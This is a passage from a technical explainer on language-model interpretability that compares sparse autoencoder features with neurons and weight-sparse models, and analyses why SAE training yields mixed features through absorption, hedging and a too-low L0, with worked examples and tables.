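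The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. Only one rater judged the small sample, but the gap is very large. Features fit their explanations less well where they were only weakly active, and Bricken and colleagues suggested that some of the feature directions might be slightly off.

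The researchers also tested whether the features reflected the model or just the text by randomly shuffling the transformer's trained weights and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of this SAE's features responded to single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer features therefore depend on what the transformer learned.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied the multi-layer transformers Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly their residual streams. They compared SAE features with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions along which their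 distribution is least like a normal distribution.

In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives on an automated measure of interpretability. The advantage shrank with depth: in layer 4 of the small model the features were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The residual stream's coordinates did no better than random directions, as the rotation argument predicts, so beating them isn't evidence that SAE features are more interpretable than MLP neurons. In the MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues found many features that were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

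Templeton and colleagues extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), and researchers at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) that an SAE can now have millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. Researchers therefore base most claims about how clean features are on scores from language models.

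### How an automated interpretation score is made

An automated interpretation score measures how well a written description of a unit predicts when the unit fires. One language model writes the description, and another uses it to make predictions. Cunningham and colleagues, following a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons, did this in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 50,000 snippets of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the feature's value on every token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
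2. They took the 20 snippets with the highest values, showed five of them to GPT-4 along with the values, and asked it to explain when the feature fires.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5 and asked it to predict the feature's value on each token of ten other snippets, five with high values and five chosen at random.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual values, which is the score.

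A perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature with the negative score was explained as "actions performed by a subject or object", and one of the higher-scoring features as words beginning with "w". The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so these five are a fair but tiny sample. They suggest that an SAE feature can be much easier to explain than the alternatives and still have an explanation that predicts its activations poorly.

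Bricken and colleagues used Claude for both roles and tested it on snippets from across the range of activity. They also asked it to judge, from the explanation alone, which next tokens a unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of compute and is mostly unnecessary for SAE features, which are zero on nearly all tokens. Whether the feature fires at all matters most, so Paulo and colleagues replaced the prediction task with yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the judge uses the explanation to identify which of several snippets activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the judge determines whether the feature fires on those tokens. Detection tests whether the explanation picks out the right contexts,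 and fuzzing tests whether it picks out the right words.

They scored each feature on 100 snippets where it fired and 100 where it did not, with ten of the active snippets drawn from each tenth of the feature's range of activity. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both, and an untrained SAE scored 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Human ratings of the same explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

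The explanation of a feature depends on which snippets the explainer is given. Given the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This explanation scored 0.74 for detection. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer added "buff" and "Buffy", from the television series, and the score rose to 0.93. The higher-scoring explanation makes the feature look less like a single concept.

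Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a version of detection with 14 snippets per feature: two with the highest values, two sampled with a preference for higher values, and ten chosen at random. If none of the random snippets activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right on ten of the 14, or 71 per cent. The basic procedure has otherwise changed little. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also has one language model write an explanation and then predict from it, for SAEs trained on Dream-7B, a model that generates text by diffusion.

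### How features compare with neurons

SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Only part of this gap arises because features fire rarely, which makes them easier to describe. When the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token and treated the rest as zero, the neurons became easier to explain but still scored well below the features.

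Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lower in the earliest layers and then stayed roughly constant, without the decline in later layers that Cunningham and colleagues had reported. Differences in the models or the scoring may explain the discrepancy. Cunningham and colleagues had also suspected that features near the output are best explained by what they make the model write, and Paulo and colleagues found an example in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Activating this feature makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

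In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used five datasets of labelled texts instead of written explanations, and treated each label, such as a news topic or an emotion, as a concept. For each concept, they listed the 50 units with the highest average activity in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. For four news topics, about 30 per cent of the listed units were in all four lists when the units were the model's own, compared with about 10 per cent when they were features from an SAE with 16,000 features.

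A unit that is active for two concepts may still distinguish them if its values are high for one and low for the other. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full distribution of each unit's values for each of the k concepts:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of all the distributions mixed together minus the average entropy of the separate ones. Separability is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For example, suppose a unit is either on or off, and the two concepts are positive and negative film reviews. If the unit is on for 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones, the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate distribution has 0.72 bits. The JSD is therefore 0.28 bits, and the separability is √0.28, or 0.53.

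| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.259 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| AG News (four topics) | 0.339 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| Emotions | 0.296 | 0.431 | 0.427 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.183 | 0.386 | 0.219 |

Both SAEs had higher average scores than the model on every dataset, by varying amounts. On film reviews, the improvement from 0.259 to 0.392 is equivalent to replacing an on-or-off unit that splits the classes 65 to 35 with one that splits them 73 to 27. Making the SAE sparser usually raised the score but sometimes lowered it. On SST-2, for example, cutting the average number of active features from 116 to 55 reduced separability by 18 per cent.

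These results are weaker evidence against neurons than they seem. Fereidouni and colleagues call the model's units "neurons", but they measured coordinates of the residual stream, and we have little reason to expect those to line up with concepts. The scoring also favours units that fire rarely. Any unit that fires for only one concept scores 1, so a feature that fired on a single review would count as perfectly separable. The best evidence that features are cleaner than MLP neurons therefore comes from Bricken and colleagues and from Paulo and colleagues, who both found a clear gap using different models and methods.

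### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with learned features by looking for the units a model needs for a given task, rather than the text that makes a unit fire. These units and their connections make up a circuit. Recent work on circuits had mostly used SAE features or similar learned units because researchers assumed that a circuit of neurons would be too large and tangled.

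Arora and colleagues' main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model is given the start of a sentence and has to predict the right form of the next verb. After "The parents", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", or "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. The two sentences in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

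They measured the model's preference, m, as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.) To test a circuit, they let its units work normally and fixed every other unit at its average value. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's units and letting the others work. With everything fixed, the preference falls to a baseline, m(none). The two measures are:

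faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(everything else) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 logits above the wrong one, and the baseline difference is 0. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Both measures are necessary because a circuit may reproduce the behaviour by itself even though the rest of the model can also do so without it.

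Two changes of method made neurons competitive. The first was to use neuron activations from just before the down-projection, the second matrix in an MLP block, whereas earlier comparisons had used that matrix's outputs. With this change, Arora and colleagues got similar results with circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the neurons are a privileged basis and the outputs are not. For example, if one neuron tracked whether the subject is plural, the down-projection would spread its value over many output coordinates, so a circuit made of those coordinates would have to include many of them.

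They also changed how they chose the units. There are far too many possible circuits to test them all, so they estimated the effect of each unit and kept those with the largest effects. They began with a common method called Integrated Gradients. For a unit with value v on the original sentence and v′ on its partner, the estimate is

effect = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v

Computing the gradient ∂m/∂v at ten points along the path is slow, and the estimates can be inaccurate in deep models. Neurons chosen this way still formed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did.

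Switching to RelP closed the gap. RelP uses a simplified copy of the model that replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to match the step's effect on the current input. For example, normalisation divides a vector by its size, and RelP treats that size as a constant. The copy gives the same output as the model on this input, but its gradients are easier to interpret, and RelP needs only one pass through it.

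RelP also corrects for double counting in products. Each neuron in Llama depends on the product of two readings of the residual stream. If the readings are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, a total of 12. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to choose the units, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

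With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, and the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions as two units. Circuits made from the public Llama Scope SAEs, which each have eight times as many features as the activation vectors have dimensions, were no sparser.

The comparison gave the SAEs one advantage, because an SAE circuit could include an "error" unit. This counts as a single unit but holds an entire vector, containing everything the SAE failed to reconstruct at one layer and token. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, where the researchers used a different collection of SAEs. The result did not depend on matched pairs of sentences, since neurons still formed small circuits when the researchers compared each unit's value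 with zero instead.

### What small circuits say about single neurons

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each of those neurons stands for one concept. For example, a neuron might respond both to plural nouns and to text about chemistry. Because the agreement sentences never mention chemistry, in this experiment that neuron would look exactly like one that responds only to plurals.

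Arora and colleagues' own results include neurons that seem to be polysemantic. They looked up automatic descriptions of the neurons in a circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons in Llama can take positive or negative values, so each has one description for each sign. One of the most influential neurons at the subject, number 725 in layer 19, has positive values on text about production processes in chemistry and negative values on French words such as "pourrait" ("could") and "va" ("goes"). Another, number 8600 in layer 25, has one description about the word "Times" and another about words that introduce lists. These descriptions may be poor, but they give no reason to call the neurons monosemantic.

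Other neurons look cleaner. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 is positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in languages other than English, such as the German "werden". Both patterns involve plurals, since two people joined by "and" take a plural verb.

The agreement task is also narrow. All four templates depend on the same singular-plural distinction, which matters in almost every English sentence. A model may well have dedicated neurons for something so common and still store rarer concepts in superposition. Performance on this task is therefore weak evidence about how neurons represent a medical condition or a character in a novel.

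Arora and colleagues also tested the version of Llama trained to follow instructions on a more varied task, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital is Austin. For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Earlier work on a different model had found similar groups using learned features. When they multiplied the values of the neurons in each group by a constant, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

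Turning down one neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the questions in the set. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent and understandable role in a task. It is weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because the researchers chose the 23 by hand and did not assign roles to the other 234. They had also removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced. Even some of the selected neurons do not fit their labels closely. For example, one of the two in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston.

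Circuits of neurons are also hard to understand. In the agreement task, Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe neurons.

Their strongest argument for neurons is that SAEs don't fully reconstruct a model's activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary preserved 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss, and their largest preserved 94.5 per cent. An explanation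 in terms of SAE features therefore omits part of what the model does, or puts it into error terms that nobody can interpret. Neurons leave nothing out, because they are the numbers the model computes with. They also need no extra training, and researchers can follow them throughout a model's own training. SAE features have other problems too, such as one concept splitting across several features.

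Neurons leave no reconstruction error, which is an advantage when the goal is to account for everything a model does. This does not show that neurons are meaningful units, because a random rotation of them would also preserve every activation exactly. Neurons differ from a random rotation in that the nonlinearity acts on them one at a time and, as Arora and colleagues found, circuits are small when described in terms of neurons.

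They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of learned dictionary compare it with MLP neurons. Their results justify that, at least for tracing how a model performs a known task. But human ratings and automated scores still favour SAE features for finding units whose meaning stays the same across all kinds of text.

### Training models to have cleaner neurons

This comparison looks at the neurons and learned features of a model that has already been trained. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the idea of training a model whose own units are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

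Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many units. The restriction also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, which the training method does not allow.

Bricken and colleagues abandoned an approach that limited the number of active neurons. Gao and colleagues instead mainly restricted the connections, limiting activity only mildly by allowing one in four activations to be nonzero. They found that models with sparser weights could have more units active at once before those units became polysemantic.

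They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with all other units fixed at their average values. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary, dense transformer that predicted code equally well.

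Some of these circuits are small enough to understand completely. One uses 12 units and nine connections to select a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. An early neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

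Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that this average would weaken as a list got longer, causing the model to make mistakes on long nested lists. The model made these mistakes even with all its other units working normally. They could also cause errors by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Predicting new errors is a much more demanding test of an explanation than describing the text on which a unit fires.

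Even so, when Gao and colleagues checked the circuit for quotation marks on the full range of training text, only some of its units were monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that wider models might solve this, but also that a little superposition may be useful to a network.

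A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

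They therefore also tried using a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the value of the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit to how the dense model ended a line of code had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

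## Why does training a sparse autoencoder produce mixed features?

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often mix concepts because mixing lowers the training loss, which favours accurate reconstruction with few active features. When concepts tend to occur together, mixed features can achieve this better than a dictionary with one feature per concept. A better optimizer would not separate the concepts in such cases, because the mixed dictionary has the lower loss.

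Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data. Researchers choose a set of concepts, give each one a direction, and decide how often it appears. They make each activation vector by adding up the directions of the concepts present in it. They can then compare the learned features with the true directions, which nobody knows for a language model.

### Feature absorption

Some concepts imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" needs both to be active on that word. The sparsity penalty is lower if only one is active.

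Let v₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and v₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation vector is v₁ for "sun" and v₁ + v₂ for "short". Two different SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly:

| SAE | Feature | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Value on "sun" | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | v₁ | v₁ | 1 | 1 |
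| Separate | 2 | v₂ | v₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 1 | v₁ − v₂ | v₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 2 | v₂ | v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the feature values add up to 2 in the first SAE and 1 in the second, so the second has the lower sparsity penalty. The second SAE's first feature looks like a "starts with S" feature, but it does not activate on "short", where the more specific feature adds both directions to the reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for this.

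They also proved that the loss falls steadily on the way from the first SAE to the second. If the first feature's encoder row is v₁ − δv₂ and the second feature's decoder direction is v₂ + δv₁, the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. The total on "short" is 2 − δ, so training tends to push δ up to 1. The proof allows decoder directions to grow longer, which SAEs usually forbid. If every direction must have length 1, the total still falls, but only from 2 to √2. TopK SAEs have no penalty to reduce, but absorption still frees one of their k active features for something else.

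In a test with four synthetic concepts and four features, the SAE recovered every concept when they all occurred independently. When one concept (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific concept's feature and recovered the other two cleanly. Partial absorption occurred even when the specific concept came with the general one only 95 per cent of the time. The general feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

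The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that represents starting with S. Feature 1085 contained only about a fifth as much of that direction as feature 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of it.

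They then checked whether the model used this contribution. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than removing any other feature did. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the word-specific feature carried the information about the first letter.

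"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in its place. However, the count covers only first letters, an unusually tidy set of concepts in which every word has exactly one right answer.

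A dictionary with spare features can also reduce the number active at once by combining independent concepts. For example, it could represent three colours and four shapes with seven separate features, two of which are active for any coloured shape. If it instead used twelve combined features, such as "red triangle", only one would be active for each coloured shape. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) lists this "feature composition" alongside absorption as a problem that grows with dictionary size.

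### Feature hedging

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different problem, because it can leave a concept without a feature of its own. That concept still adds to the reconstruction error, and other features can reduce the error by including a little of the concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with an SAE that had one feature for two concepts.

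To see what such an SAE should learn, suppose its feature fires exactly when concept 1 is present and always with the same value. The SAE then has two possible outputs: its constant vector c when concept 1 is absent, and c + d when it is present. The squared error is smallest when each output equals the average activation vector for its case, which gives

d = v₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] v₂

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that concept 2 is present when concept 1 is. The feature is pure only if concept 2 is equally likely with and without concept 1. This simple formula matches the pattern that Chanin and colleagues found in training:

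| Relation between the concepts | P(2 \| 1) | P(2 \| not 1) | Predicted amount of v₂ | Feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Pure |
| 2 occurs only with 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much v₂ as v₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some v₂ if the sparsity penalty is low |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of v₂ |

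In the second row, the trained feature contains slightly more of concept 2 than the formula predicts. This is because the encoder also picks up concept 2, so the feature fires more strongly when both concepts are present. Allowing for that raises the prediction to 0.24. In the first row, concept 2 is still present in the constant vector, at its average strength of 0.2.

A stronger sparsity penalty helps only with positive correlation, where the mixed feature fires a little on concept 2 alone, which increases the penalty. If concept 2 never occurs alone, mixing it in doesn't make the feature fire more often. A negative component of concept 2 doesn't either. Giving the SAE a second feature solved the problem for the two correlated pairs. For the pair in which one concept implies the other, a second feature leads to absorption instead.

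Chanin and colleagues tested for mixed features indirectly, because nobody can compare a language model's features with its true concepts. If existing features contain parts of a missing concept, they should lose those parts once the concept gets its own feature. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new features, and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and compared this with the movement in an identical SAE without added features and with movement along random directions.

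The old features shifted, especially in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer. The effect was smaller in wider SAEs but still above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. In one case, a newly added feature fired on HTML that loads style sheets. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. The theory predicts related pairs like this one, though this is a single example.

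A wider dictionary has less hedging but more absorption than a narrower one.

### An L0 that is too low

An SAE with enough features for every concept will still mix concepts if too few features can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) began with five synthetic concepts, each present 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average. One of the five was correlated with the other four. When the SAE's L0, the average number of features active at once, was also 2, it learned all five exactly.

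They then started an SAE from that correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved the SAE away from the solution, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the concept they were correlated with. The amount was negative when the correlation was negative, and the features stayed pure when there was no correlation.

A feature that mixes two concepts can have a lower reconstruction error than one that represents a single concept. Suppose concept 1 occurs alone 40 per cent of the time, both concepts occur together 40 per cent of the time, and neither occurs in the remaining 20 per cent. Only one feature may be active. If it reconstructs only concept 1, it misses concept 2 whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If it instead points along a mix of the two concept directions, 0.6v₁ + 0.4v₂, the error is 0.31 when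 concept 1 occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur, which lowers the average to 0.154.

If the two concepts ever occur together like this, turning the feature by some amount always lowers the loss. Turning it by a small angle θ, in radians, lowers the error on tokens with both concepts by about 2θ and raises it on tokens with only the first by about θ². For θ = 0.1, the decrease is about 0.2 and the increase about 0.01. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extended this argument to any number of concepts. In the two-concept calculation, they held the second feature fixed on concept 2, so it was never active. If it can move too, it can point halfway between the concepts and handle the tokens that contain both, which reduces the error to zero. Mixing then lowers the loss even more.

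They also built a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so here they would reject the correct dictionary. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixed but many were correct, whereas with an L0 of 5 every feature was mixed. SAEs that began training with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that began at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover from the low start.

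In a real model nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the overlap between decoder directions, which increases when features contain parts of the same concepts. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few SAE features also worked best around that value. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence they are too sparse.

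One L0 may not suit every concept. In *A is for Absorption*, the public Gemma SAEs had the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that an intermediate L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. This may be why a high L0 did less harm in their tests to JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature. The overlap measure is more convincing as a warning that an L0 is far too low than as a way to find the exact value.

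### A general account of the trade-off

In each of these cases, a mixed feature lets the SAE reconstruct more with fewer active features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) tries to describe this in one theory, treating polysemanticity as a third quantity to measure alongside reconstruction error and L0.

To measure it, take the cosine between each SAE feature's direction and every ground-truth concept, and keep the largest squared value:

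polysemanticity = average over features of (1 − largest cos²)

A feature that points along one concept contributes 0. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each, so it contributes ½, and an equal mixture of three contributes ⅔. The same formula applies to encoder rows. In the absorption example, the general feature has a mixed encoder row and the specific feature has a mixed decoder direction, so the SAE's encoder and decoder both score above zero. The measure does not penalize missing concepts or duplicate features, so a dictionary containing only copies of one pure feature would score a perfect 0.

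Their first theorem states that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best L0 for a given error, or the best error for a given L0. The result needs no assumptions about the data, but it is weak because no restriction on the allowed SAEs can improve the best one available. It doesn't establish how much, if at all, requiring single-concept features worsens L0 or error.

To put a number on the cost, Mencattini and colleagues simplify the problem. All concepts are perpendicular, and each is either absent or present with strength 1. The SAE has no offsets or constant vector, and each feature writes a plain sum of concepts with no fractions. For monosemantic dictionaries they then derive a simple rule:

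error + L0 = mean number of active concepts

In a monosemantic dictionary, each concept present on a token adds 1 either to the number of active features, if its feature fires, or to the squared error, if it has no feature. Such a dictionary can lower one of these by raising the other, but it can't reduce their sum. A mixed dictionary can, because one active feature may account for two concepts.

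### Three concepts, two features

Take concepts i, j and k, and an SAE with only two features, both of which may be active at once. The concepts occur in these combinations:

| Present | i | j | k | i, j | i, k | j, k | i, j, k | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Concepts i and j are each present 35 per cent of the time and k 20 per cent, so the mean number of active concepts is 0.90.

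A dictionary with separate features for j and k misses i whenever it occurs, which gives an error of 0.35. If a joint feature that writes i and j together, and fires only when both are present, replaces the j feature, the dictionary makes an error only when exactly one of i and j is present. There are four such combinations, each with probability 0.05, so the error is 0.20.

The general condition for the joint feature to win this comparison is

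P(i, j) + P(i, j, k) > P(j) + P(j, k)

where each term is the probability of exactly that combination. The left side is how often the joint feature recovers an i that the separate features would miss. The right side is how often we lose a j that occurs without i. Here 0.20 + 0.05 is greater than 0.05 + 0.05, and the difference of 0.15 is exactly the reduction in error.

But j and k are not the best pair of concepts to represent separately. The full comparison is:

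| Dictionary | Error | L0 | Error + L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| j and k | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| i and k | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| i and j | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| i-with-j and k | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Separate features for i and j have the same error as the mixed dictionary, so the mixed dictionary is better than this pair only on L0. If k were more common, the mixed dictionary would have a lower error than every separate pair. For example, if k occurs alone 25 per cent of the time and no concept is present 30 per cent of the time, the best separate pair has an error of 0.35 and the mixed dictionary's error is still 0.20.

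The joint feature in this example is also slightly unrealistic, because it is assumed to be inactive when only one of i and j is present. A feature that points halfway between i and j has a reading of 1.41 when both are present and 0.71 when only one is. It needs a threshold to stay inactive in the second case, and the simplified SAE has no offset to provide one. Without a threshold, the feature fires at half strength when only one concept is present and reconstructs half of i and half of j, for a squared error of ½ instead of 1. The dictionary's error then falls to 0.10 with an L0 of 0.65. Both are lower than with separate features for i and j, so dropping this simplification strengthens the case for mixing.

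### What the theory leaves open

The assumption of perpendicular concepts is harder to drop. It rules out superposition, the problem SAEs were meant to solve. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, where the directions have to overlap. Tightening the limit on any one of L0, error or polysemanticity still worsened what the SAEs could achieve on the other two. This suggests that the trade-off also exists under superposition, but the simple sum of error and L0 no longer has to hold.

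In language models, concepts also vary in strength, and some may not be single directions. Nobody knows the full list of concepts or how often each combination occurs, so nobody can calculate how much extra error or L0 a monosemantic dictionary would have. The theory explains why training an SAE might produce mixed features, but not how much of the mixing in any real SAE it accounts for.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is only a rough guide to this. Two common concepts can often occur together even if they are independent, and in the paper's model an SAE may then merge them. One of the paper's conclusions depends heavily on leaving out the constant vector.

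The training experiments suggest the opposite for SAEs with a constant vector. In the one-feature test, the constant absorbed the average amount of the missing concept, and the feature stayed pure when the concepts were independent. Features also stayed pure at an L0 of 1.8 when the concepts were uncorrelated. Without a constant, turning a feature towards a concept it sometimes occurs with always helps, so the theory cannot explain the negative components that appear when concepts are negatively correlated. Correlation therefore seems to predict mixing better than joint occurrence does when a dictionary is too narrow or its L0 is slightly too low. Joint occurrence may be enough to cause mixing when the dictionary has spare features, as with "red triangle".

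### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, for which Bussmann and colleagues trained several nested dictionaries. The smallest uses only the first features of the full dictionary, the next uses those and some more, and the largest uses all of them. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself, and the loss adds up all their errors.

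This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the "starts with S" feature fires on "short", the small dictionary outputs v₁ and has a squared error of 1. If absorption stops the feature from firing, the small dictionary outputs nothing and has an error of 2. Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, this extra error outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty from absorption.

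Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features across a batch of tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
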